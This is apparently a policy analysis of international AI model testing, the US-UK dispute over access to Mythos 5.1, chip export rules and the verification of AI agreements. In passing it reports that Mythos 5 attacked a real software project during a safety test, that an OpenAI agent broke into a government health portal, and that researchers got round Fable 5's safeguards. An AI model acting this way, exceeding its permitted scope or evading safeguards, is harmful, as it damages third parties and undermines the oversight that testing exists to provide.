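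A bad result can still delay a release if the developer takes it seriously. At the same hearing, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company would immediately investigate a warning from UK AISI or the intelligence services, and could then pause training or deployment or decide not to offer the model. Anthropic's Liam Booth-Smith said his company would withdraw a model if one of these bodies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, both also said that developers do not fully control models that other companies host.

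These promises have some value because the companies made them in public to a committee that can call them back. But the developer decides what counts as convincing. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. This shows that a frontier developer will sometimes accept a delay, but not that a government tester could have imposed one.

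### What the agreements promise

Few of these agreements are public in full, and the published ones promise less than the practice described above. The memorandum that OpenAI and the British government signed in July 2025 is, by its own terms, voluntary and not legally binding. UK AISI also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. In August 2024 the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after release, but the announcement only summarised the terms. CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

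Agreements between governments mostly cover testing methods. In April 2024 Britain and the United States published a memorandum between their AI safety institutes, which planned to develop a common approach to testing, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and explore staff exchanges. The institutes soon went further by testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They published their joint evaluation on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model came out.

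The memorandum's standing is now doubtful. The Biden administration signed it, and the American institute has since changed its name twice and lost staff. In September 2025 the Trump administration agreed to a broader technology deal with Britain that included closer work between the institutes, but three months later the press reported that the United States had suspended the deal. Neither agreement entitled Britain to pre-release access to American companies' models, so the White House could make its 2026 request without breaking either.

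Other governments have their own arrangements. Japan's institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. UK AISI announced an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. Narayan, the AI minister, said in the British government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* that no country could tackle such risks alone. But UK AISI can share its methods with Australia much more easily than it can share an American company's unreleased model, because sharing the model probably requires the company's permission and perhaps the US government's.

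### Joint tests by the network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten founding members include the British and American institutes, has mostly avoided the problem of access by testing models that were already public. In its first exercise, in November 2024, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that anyone could download from Meta. The tests covered academic knowledge, use of several languages, and whether the model made up facts when it was supposed to rely on a given text. The testers learned that small differences in how each institute set up the same test could change the score.

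Singapore led a second exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Nine members of the network tested the safeguards of two downloadable models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get round the safeguards. The safeguards held better in some languages than in others. The testers also compared an AI model's judgements of the answers with human ones and found that the AI's reliability varied. An institute that tested only in English, or relied only on an AI judge, could therefore reach a different conclusion about the same model.

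The United States is not on the paper's list of participants. Its absence made little practical difference because no government or company had to approve the use of these models.

In a third exercise, members tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cyber-attacks. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the participants were mainly interested in problems of method, and less in how capable the models were.

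The three exercises probably made the members' tests easier to compare, and smaller institutes gained experience they could not easily have got alone. The exercises did not give the network a way to examine an unreleased model together. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered UK AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A country that accepts can learn to run the tests, but it will still need access to a model.

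### The dispute of September and October 2026

British ministers had grounds to expect early access. On 16 June, four days after the American export order that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been among only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Despite the order, UK AISI was able to test Mythos 5 in July.

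Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving UK AISI access to it, the Financial Times reported. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its release the previous week.

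De Zoete wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, that Anthropic had "made clear" at the launch that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to the text in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The company said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

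On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Its sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) recounts that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Neither company commented.

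On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. Representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In a speech the next day, Narayan said Britain had worked with the US government and the developers to "retain" access. He credited talks at the United Nations and a meeting of AI executives that King Charles had hosted in Scotland. He said UK AISI was already evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list all the models or mention Mythos 5.1.

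The public evidence for each part of this story varies a good deal.

| Claim | On the record | From unnamed sources | Unknown or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | De Zoete's letter | Financial Times | Whether Anthropic wanted to supply it |
| The White House asked for a delay | No | Politico; a British official to Bloomberg | When it asked, and whether in writing |
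| The request was the reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 | No | Politico thought Anthropic appeared to have agreed | The causal link |
| Washington reversed the request | Narayan announced access, not a reversal | The Telegraph | Whether the permission has conditions or an end date |

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* treats the third claim as fact. It may well be true, but Anthropic may instead have applied the restrictions on Mythos 5 to the new version without any further request about British testers. When Washington relaxed its June order, it allowed only approved American organisations to use Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still negotiating wider access.

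Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that UK AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. UK AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1 for longer, and ministers never confirmed that it had lost access to other companies' models.

### The case for testing in America first

The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. That reason is easy to defend. If a new model can find weaknesses in government networks, officials need time to repair them, and every additional group that handles the model in the meantime adds some risk. The Zero Energy result suggests how cheap an attack might be for someone who has such a model without its safeguards, and testers often want that version.

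In the July test, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while UK AISI was in charge, which makes the concern about foreign testers more concrete. American developers had similar failures in their own tests, so the incident supports stricter containment everywhere rather than trusting only American testers. Still, a US official could reasonably want fewer tests of this kind until containment improves.

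Britain and other allies also have systems to protect. In the same week as Politico's story, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, CNA reported. The United States could benefit from British help with testing, since British testers may find a weakness that American testers missed, and UK AISI's annual budget of about £66 million is roughly eight times that of its American counterpart.

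The effect of the delay depends on how long before release the model is ready for outside testers. If it is ready 21 days before and the American review takes 7 days, UK AISI has 14 days left, enough for the 10 days of testing it needs. If the review takes 14 days, only 7 remain, and UK AISI must shorten its tests unless the developer postpones the release. Testing at the same time would avoid this problem. CAISI has a small budget and no permanent head, so it could easily hold up the process, though the White House may have intended to use other agencies for the review.

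The official gave Politico a second explanation, which Stan also reports: the developers are American, and Washington has treated every new frontier model this way. UK AISI tested the first Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, so this explanation holds only if American officials had finished with those models first. That is possible but not publicly established. A security review delays the partners' access only until it ends, whereas a policy based on nationality could justify a delay for every future model, since OpenAI and Anthropic will remain American companies.

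### The missing commitment

Britain founded the institute, paid for it and lobbied to keep its access. The developers also supported the testing arrangements, at least in public. Booth-Smith told the Commons committee that rules for AI companies should be mandatory, and Duff Gordon wanted some mandatory elements, beginning with incident reporting. Google DeepMind and Meta did not join them in asking for new laws.

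The US government had not made a similar commitment. It was not a party to UK AISI's arrangements with the companies, had not helped write them, and had made Britain no promise that would stop it from interrupting them. If the White House was the only reason Anthropic did not supply Mythos 5.1, the company was in much the same position as a government in Putnam's account that wants to keep a promise but cannot get approval at home. An agreement can therefore fail for lack of ownership in the company's home state even when the host state and the company both want it to work.

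This is a reason to look for weak commitment in the home state, whereas the three-premise argument set out earlier locates it in host states that have to carry out other people's terms. Pre-release testing requires relatively little from the host state beyond money, skilled staff and secure rooms, but the home state has to let the model through repeatedly, even when its own officials would prefer to wait. A home state that had helped negotiate the terms might have settled the order of testing in advance, for instance by promising that British testers would wait no more than a week.

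The October reversal is weak evidence that Washington has since developed this commitment. It followed lobbying by a friendly government, and neither side has published a text. But the administration gave way within weeks, apparently without any announced concession in return, which suggests that it either saw some value in British testing or did not think the delay worth a quarrel. Since then UK AISI has published its review of the July incident alongside Anthropic's and tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so cooperation with both companies has continued. Better evidence will come when a new American model worries the White House as much as Mythos did.

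In August Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers over model access as one of ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, with power to delay or prohibit deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

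Such a law could work well for models that companies want to sell in Britain, because the regulator could keep an untested model off the market. But the committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone in Britain, so a ban on selling it there would have given the company no reason to submit it for testing. Britain would still need an agreement with a model's home state to test a model that the state keeps within its borders.

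## Agreements on access to chips and models

The US government can withhold a new model from British testers and, in much the same way, chips from foreign data centres. Other states want both, so the US can ask for something in return. How much it can ask depends on what a buyer could get elsewhere and what the buyer would still have if the US cut off access.

### How a licence gives leverage

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. US export law applies to these chips even outside the United States because their design and manufacture depend on American technology. It can also cover foreign-made servers that contain them.

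The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues the licences. An exporter must first check whether the controls cover the chip, its destination and the country where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. If the sale needs a licence, BIS reviews the application under a stated policy. A presumption of approval means BIS will normally grant the licence. Case-by-case review gives officials more discretion, and they can ask for better security or more information about the users before approving a sale. A buyer that hopes for another shipment has a reason to comply with the conditions attached to the last one.

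Since November 2026, chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation from BIS if the operator starts using them to serve certain Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, even though no chip has moved.

A customer can get computing power or AI services in several ways, which leave it exposed to very different degrees.

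| What the customer has | What it can lose | How fast | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought outright | Later shipments, repairs and software updates | Over years, as the chips age | Working chips and any models stored on them |
| Chips rented through a cloud | The computing capacity | Hours to weeks | Data and models, if it has copies elsewhere |
| Use of a hosted model | The model | Hours | The answers it has saved |

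A seller that wants leverage should therefore prefer to rent out chips or host models, while a buyer that fears being cut off should prefer to own the machines. If the seller does sell the machines outright, it has to get most of its conditions accepted before the sale.

Many arrangements mix local and foreign ownership. If an American developer's service stops running in a data centre that a Gulf company owns, the company can load another model whose files it has. Its service would be worse and it would lose some customers, but it would keep some of its business.

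### From country tiers to the rules of late 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. The United States' 18 closest partners could buy chips almost freely, while countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the rule set restrictions, exceptions and security safeguards for chips, with a separate control on powerful models.

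Most countries were in the middle tier. Organisations there without special approval could buy up to 50,000 chips per country, and a formal agreement with Washington would raise the limit to 100,000, according to 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The Biden White House said the agreements would align export controls, technology security and clean energy policy, but did not include AI model testing in that list.

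The offer never took effect. BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It went back to requiring licences for a narrower list of destinations and for companies with a parent in China or another embargoed country.

Early in 2026 the administration considered a draft replacement. According to 3DTested, a weak source for this, the draft would have required prior approval for any purchase of more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, even by a close ally, and would have practically obliged buyers of 200,000 or more to invest in American AI infrastructure. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai objected that the draft would bring even small, scattered purchases under American supervision.

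BIS released a different rule in mid-November. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes no investment condition in it. The new rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and the control on model weights, the files that contain a trained model. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

Its main target was rented compute. BIS had clarified in May that the licence requirement applied to Chinese-headquartered firms wherever they were (Tolomia, 2026), but a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could apparently still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips while operators there built data centres to serve this demand.

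Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 500 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a Chinese company. That is below the new BIS rule's threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s according to TechCrunch's calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the Chinese company increases its order to 800, the operator needs a licence, even if it splits the chips between two linked sites, because BIS adds them together. The operator would also risk breaking the rule by renting the 800 chips to a Singaporean firm that it knows is training a model for the Chinese company.

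The chip supplier has to ask the data centre operator about its customers. If the operator cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes the supplier knows enough to need a licence. Data centres that already provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed unlicensed orders more than twice as large.

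The rule requires a licence to ship the chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, adding them to some 40 countries where such shipments already needed one. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt, provided that the supplier reports to BIS every month. The commerce secretary can add more countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. A host state can therefore be added without having signed or refused anything.

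BIS also claims that some of the rentals were already illegal. It argues that a 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" based in China, and that this phrase covers chips in a third country if a Chinese company is the main remote user. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advised companies that had read the phrase more narrowly to disclose their violations. Governments that encouraged these data centres could reasonably have thought the rentals were legal, because BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export.

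Washington's own commitment to the new rule is uneven. BIS has to review the applications, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A licensing agency that did not write its rule may be weakly committed to it, like a foreign ministry in the same position. When the rule was announced, Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell was demanding to know why Commerce had not acted on a classified warning in May about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that officials suspected of smuggling, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026).

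### Selling to China for a share of the price

American policy towards China itself had loosened in the meantime. Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, which is less advanced than the GB300, and that the US government would receive 25% of the revenue. In January BIS moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

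Chips bound for China first travel from Taiwan to the United States, where an independent laboratory has to test them. The US government collects the payment as a 25% tariff when they arrive, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) describes. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* infers that only chips on which someone has paid the tariff get the easier review. The government probably collects the money on import because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

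According to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026), the laboratory's testing verifies the chip's performance specifications. It does not cover any AI model that a customer will train on the chip.

### The Emirati and Saudi arrangements

The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed a framework on AI in May 2025, when Trump visited Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that a preliminary version would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, and the rest to American companies operating there. The White House said the UAE had promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own.

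In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. Around the same time, G42 committed to stop buying Chinese equipment and to sell its stakes in Chinese companies, according to *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit.

Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between the two companies, who wrote it in consultation with both governments. Microsoft described it as binding and said it covered security, trade rules and the responsible development of AI. The commitment to responsible development comes closer to safety than anything in the licensing rules, but it is so broad that a company can make it without letting a government test a model.

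In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi company backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. The approvals came during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington, when the US and Saudi governments also announced a memorandum on AI. The Saudi and UAE arrangements are similar in form, but the UAE has since obtained better terms.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
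|---|---|---|
| Agreement between governments | Framework, May 2025 | Memorandum, November 2025 |
| Approval for the local company | G42: up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents | Humain: up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents |
| Stated conditions | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" | The same |
| Position on Huawei | G42 promised to divest | Humain vowed not to buy its equipment |
| Investment pledge in the US | $1.4 trillion | $1 trillion, up from $600 billion |
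| Large project | Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia | 500-megawatt data centre for xAI |
| Special export rule | Yes, from July 2026 | None comparable in the July rule |

According to Bloomberg's sources, the approvals fell under the agreements between governments, which include terms against diverting technology to adversaries. The sources would not describe the security conditions in detail. Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department said it would monitor compliance continuously.

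A licence caps what a company may buy, so it is a poor guide to what has arrived. In November 2025, Microsoft said it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, and had received permission in September to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Smith said the approvals had required Microsoft to meet "very strict conditions". The November approvals for G42 and Humain show only how much each company could order. At that point, Stargate UAE was due to start operating in 2026, and the xAI data centre in Saudi Arabia was still at the planning stage.

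The UAE's position improved in July 2026, when BIS issued a rule giving it more favourable treatment. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who may receive advanced chips without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but excluding state-owned companies and contractors.
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until 6 April 2027.
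- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence or must apply to join the list. BIS considers the applicant company's ability to comply and its record, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* corrects press reports that the UAE no longer faced licensing requirements, noting that BIS approves recipients by name.

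G42's approval lasts 270 days. To keep it after that, G42 and Core42 must either become "U.S. companies" or apply again. The rule does not specify how they would become American. If G42 became American, Washington could give it orders directly, as it can to other American operators abroad, and would depend less on the Emirati authorities. The UAE might still own the assets while the United States also gained legal control over the company's conduct.

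The expiry date also gives the United States leverage over G42's conduct, provided that officials actually review that conduct before renewing the approval.

### What the buyer has to give

Under the official texts, what countries must give in exchange for access varies. Agreements between governments matter in the Gulf, but many countries can import chips for their own use without an agreement or a licence. Conditions on security and diversion apply much more widely.

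| Rule | Role of a government agreement | Security conditions | Money | Testing of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200-class chips to China, January 2026 | Policy followed Trump's announcement | Security procedures and a laboratory test of the chip | 25% tariff | No |
| UAE, July 2026 | Written to be consistent with the May 2025 framework | Approval of recipients by name | UAE investment mentioned as background | No |
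| Remote access, November 2026 | None described | Checks on customers and licences for some uses | None described | None described |

The Emirati and Saudi investment pledges were probably part of the political bargain. The UAE's promise to match its own data centres with American ones looks like a direct exchange, and BIS says in the July rule that the UAE's access should not compromise the construction of digital infrastructure in the United States. But the rule does not require G42 to invest a particular sum before it can receive chips. If the UAE failed to meet its pledge, it might lose political goodwill without any company breaching the rule.

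None of these rules requires a host state to test models or accept limits on their release in return for chips. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposed that exchange, but governments have so far left it out. They trade compute mainly for protection against diversion, along with money and political alignment. Preventing diversion can contribute to safety if it keeps dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, but it does not address the risk from a dangerous model that an approved company trains on approved chips.

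### The order that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Access to models was more closely tied to safety in June 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process in which developers could give the government up to 30 days to review an advanced model before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq (2026). Anthropic showed the government its new model before releasing Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards for public use.

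Within days, according to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's legal analysis on Mondaq (2026), a US company told senior officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

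Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 read some code and found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. The government had given Anthropic only spoken evidence, and the letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this account, but Commerce published no evidence that would let outsiders compare it with the government's.

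According to Anthropic, UK AISI, the US government and private testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before the launch and had found no universal method of defeating them. Neither this result nor Britain's role in the testing protected British users or gave the British government a say in the decision.

The government restored access in stages:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
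| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts "trusted partners" and their foreign employees for Mythos 5, but leaves the requirement on Fable 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is available worldwide again |

CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026), a Reuters story, confirms the second letter. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The more dangerous model returned four days before the public version, though only to users the government had approved.

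The government still had a say in some decisions about access after the controls were lifted. In July, sources told CNBC that the government was deciding which organisations could join Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had also limited a release to selected partners in June at the government's request. After what happened to Anthropic, a developer might well agree to such a request even if no law required it.

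### Did Commerce have the power?

Commerce relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One was the Export Control Reform Act's provision for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both raise difficulties. The act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify the item. Commerce had earlier proposed controls on model weights but had never treated the model itself as controlled technology.

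Anthropic's customers also used the model over the internet, without receiving its files. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Members of Congress had proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests they thought it lacked that power. WilmerHale also doubted that the department had the power to issue the November rule on rented chips, because Congress had still not passed the bill.

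The military-intelligence ground had stronger support in the facts than in the regulation's geographic scope. Mayer Brown accepted that a model with Mythos 5's reported hacking abilities could interest hostile intelligence services. But the regulation concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, including a Canadian lawyer using Fable 5 to review a contract.

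Legion LegalTech, a company with staff in Canada, sued to have the order annulled. Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of suing. Now that the controls have been lifted, a court may have little reason to rule on the case. If it doesn't rule, the next developer to get such a letter will face the same legal uncertainty and perhaps the same 90-minute limit.

The order was also a clumsy way to put pressure on a particular country, since it cut off Americans along with everyone else. Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect customers' nationality. With that information, a developer could comply with a future order by cutting off only the citizens of one country, which would make the threat much easier for Washington to carry out.

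### How far the leverage reaches

A threat to withhold something works best if the buyer has no other supplier. Both Gulf companies have turned away from Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, which reassured the US government about leaks to China and made the companies more dependent on American suppliers. They could go back to Huawei if the terms became too harsh, but they would have to replace equipment and software, and Huawei might struggle to supply enough chips while Chinese demand is so high.

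Smuggling mainly weakens leverage over buyers that American rules already exclude. By Epoch AI's estimate, smugglers had taken far more chips to China by the end of 2025 than were approved for G42 or Humain, even allowing for the greater speed of the GB300. A Gulf government building a showpiece data centre with OpenAI has less use for smuggled chips, because it needs technical support and regular deliveries, and the building is in public view.

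Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, weaken the threat of cutting off access to a hosted model. Once a hospital has the files and suitable machines, an order to the developer can't stop it from using the model. The best open-weight models are usually weaker than the best hosted ones, and running them takes staff and hardware. Open-weight models are more useful for ordinary office work than for finding the software vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find.

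A government that buys access to a hosted American model can run an open-weight model on its own machines as a backup in case it is cut off. Suppose the hosted model is worth 100 a year to the government, and the backup would cost 10 a year and provide 60 of that value if the hosted model were unavailable all year. The backup is worthwhile if the government thinks the probability of such a year is more than one in six. If open-weight models improve and the backup provides 80, the probability only needs to be more than one in eight.

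Once the government has the first backup, it loses 40 instead of 100 if the hosted model is cut off for a year, so a supplier can get much less by threatening a cut-off. A cut-off that frightens buyers into preparing for the next one therefore reduces the supplier's leverage. The June order may have had only a modest effect of this kind. It lasted 18 days, and if one such interruption happened each year, the backup would reduce the government's yearly loss by only about 3. For the backup to be worthwhile, a government would have to fear a longer interruption or care about more than the average loss, as a health service or an army might.

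American governments also struggle to keep their threats constant. In 2025, BIS adopted an Affiliates Rule that extended controls to companies connected with those on its blacklists. Less than two months later, it suspended the rule until November 2026 because of trade talks with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang also spent much of 2025 lobbying for fewer restrictions. A buyer that sees controls come and go may wait for better terms.

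None of these limits explains why the Gulf arrangements omit safety testing. A testing condition would place little burden on the UAE or Saudi Arabia, because American companies would supply many of the most capable models in their data centres and do most of the work. Both states have accepted more awkward demands, such as giving up Huawei. The United States probably could have obtained a promise to keep untested models off the new machines, but it would then have had to decide what counts as an adequate test and apply that standard to American developers too.

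## Checking compliance and answering a breach

Had Washington made the Gulf states promise to keep untested models off their new machines, someone would still have had to find out whether they kept the promise, and do something if they did not. People usually call all of this enforcement, but the word covers four separate things:

- a duty clear enough for outsiders to tell whether a state or company has met it
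- detection of a failure to meet it
- a decision, by someone with the authority to make it, that the failure was a breach
- a cost imposed for the breach

An arrangement can have one of these without the others. In June 2026 the US government imposed a heavy cost on Anthropic within 90 minutes but published no evidence of the danger. In September UK AISI knew it had not received Mythos 5.1, but could not call this a breach because Anthropic had no legal duty to supply the model. The US–China incident channel could help with detection, though the two governments have not yet defined what counts as an incident.

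### When keeping an agreement pays

No court can make the United States or China keep an agreement on AI, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing. Whether it is self-enforcing depends on what a country would gain from a breach and what it would later lose.

Suppose a state can break the agreement once and gain g. The other parties detect the breach with probability p. If they do, they stop cooperating, which costs the state L in every later period. The state discounts the future by d, so a loss of 1 in the next period counts as d today, and a loss of 1 in the period after that counts as d². The losses dL + d²L + d³L and so on add up to dL/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement therefore pays if

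g ≤ p·d·L/(1 − d)

With g = 10, L = 2 and d = 0.9, a state loses 18 in total if its breach is detected, so p must be at least 10/18, or about 0.56, to deter a breach. With d = 0.8 the state loses only 8, so it gains from a breach even if the others are certain to catch it.

A patient government can also have a low d. If it sees a 10% chance each period that the agreement will collapse for some unrelated reason, it has less to lose by breaking the agreement. A d of 0.9 then falls to 0.81 and the total loss from a breach falls to about 8.5, so the government gains overall by breaching.

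Slow detection has a similar effect. Suppose d is 0.9 and the other parties always discover the breach, but their response starts five periods later than in the example. The loss is then worth 10.6 today, barely enough to deter the state. One more period of delay reduces it to 9.6, which is too little.

The hardest case is a government that thinks a short lead in AI would be decisive. An essay in Lawfare describes a race between the United States and China whose participants believe the winner will "rule the world". The essay calls the race misguided, partly because coming second could mean annihilation in a war. But the belief can undermine an agreement even if it is wrong. It raises g, and it makes punishment seem less likely to matter, since a state that is far enough ahead may no longer need anyone's cooperation. Suppose a government thinks the breach has probability q of putting it beyond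 punishment. With d = 0.9, its expected loss from certain detection falls to 18(1 − q), which is less than 10 once q exceeds about 0.44. Hiring more inspectors cannot increase that loss, because p is already 1.

Catching the breach early can help, because training a large model takes weeks or months. Suppose the other parties can stop any training run they discover, and the state then keeps only 4 of the 10 it hoped to gain. It still gets 10 if nobody notices the run. With d = 0.9, the required p falls from 0.56 to about 0.42. Even the state with d = 0.8 will keep the agreement if p is at least 0.72. A check during training may therefore be worth more than an equally reliable check on the finished model.

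The inequality leaves out false alarms. If inspectors sometimes wrongly accuse a state of a breach, that state has less reason to comply, because its partners may punish it even when it does.

### Checking chips and training

A state that secretly trains a very large model needs many chips running for a long time. For example, 10,000 H100s, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 10^25 operations if they ran for 30 days at 40% of that speed. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risks. Inspectors who know how many chips a site has and how long they ran can calculate an upper limit on the training done there without seeing the model.

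A chip's location is the easiest thing to check from a distance. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside the chip, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Dubai within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, nearly 6,000 kilometres from Dubai, would need about 60 milliseconds. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that works partly this way. The check does not reveal who is using the chip, and a chip that its owner keeps offline will not answer.

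A register would record each chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onwards. Registering new chips would be fairly easy, because TSMC makes almost all the leading ones. Chips already sold are harder to register, and smugglers will not declare theirs. Inspectors can test a register by sampling. If 200 of the 10,000 chips registered at a site are missing, an inspector who asks to see 150 chosen at random from the register has a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing.

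Researchers already use satellite images to find large data centres and estimate their size. To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors need records of the workloads. An operator can falsify these records, and accurate ones may reveal trade secrets. One proposal is to attach monitoring devices to the data centre's cables and re-run samples of the declared work on a machine that both sides trust.

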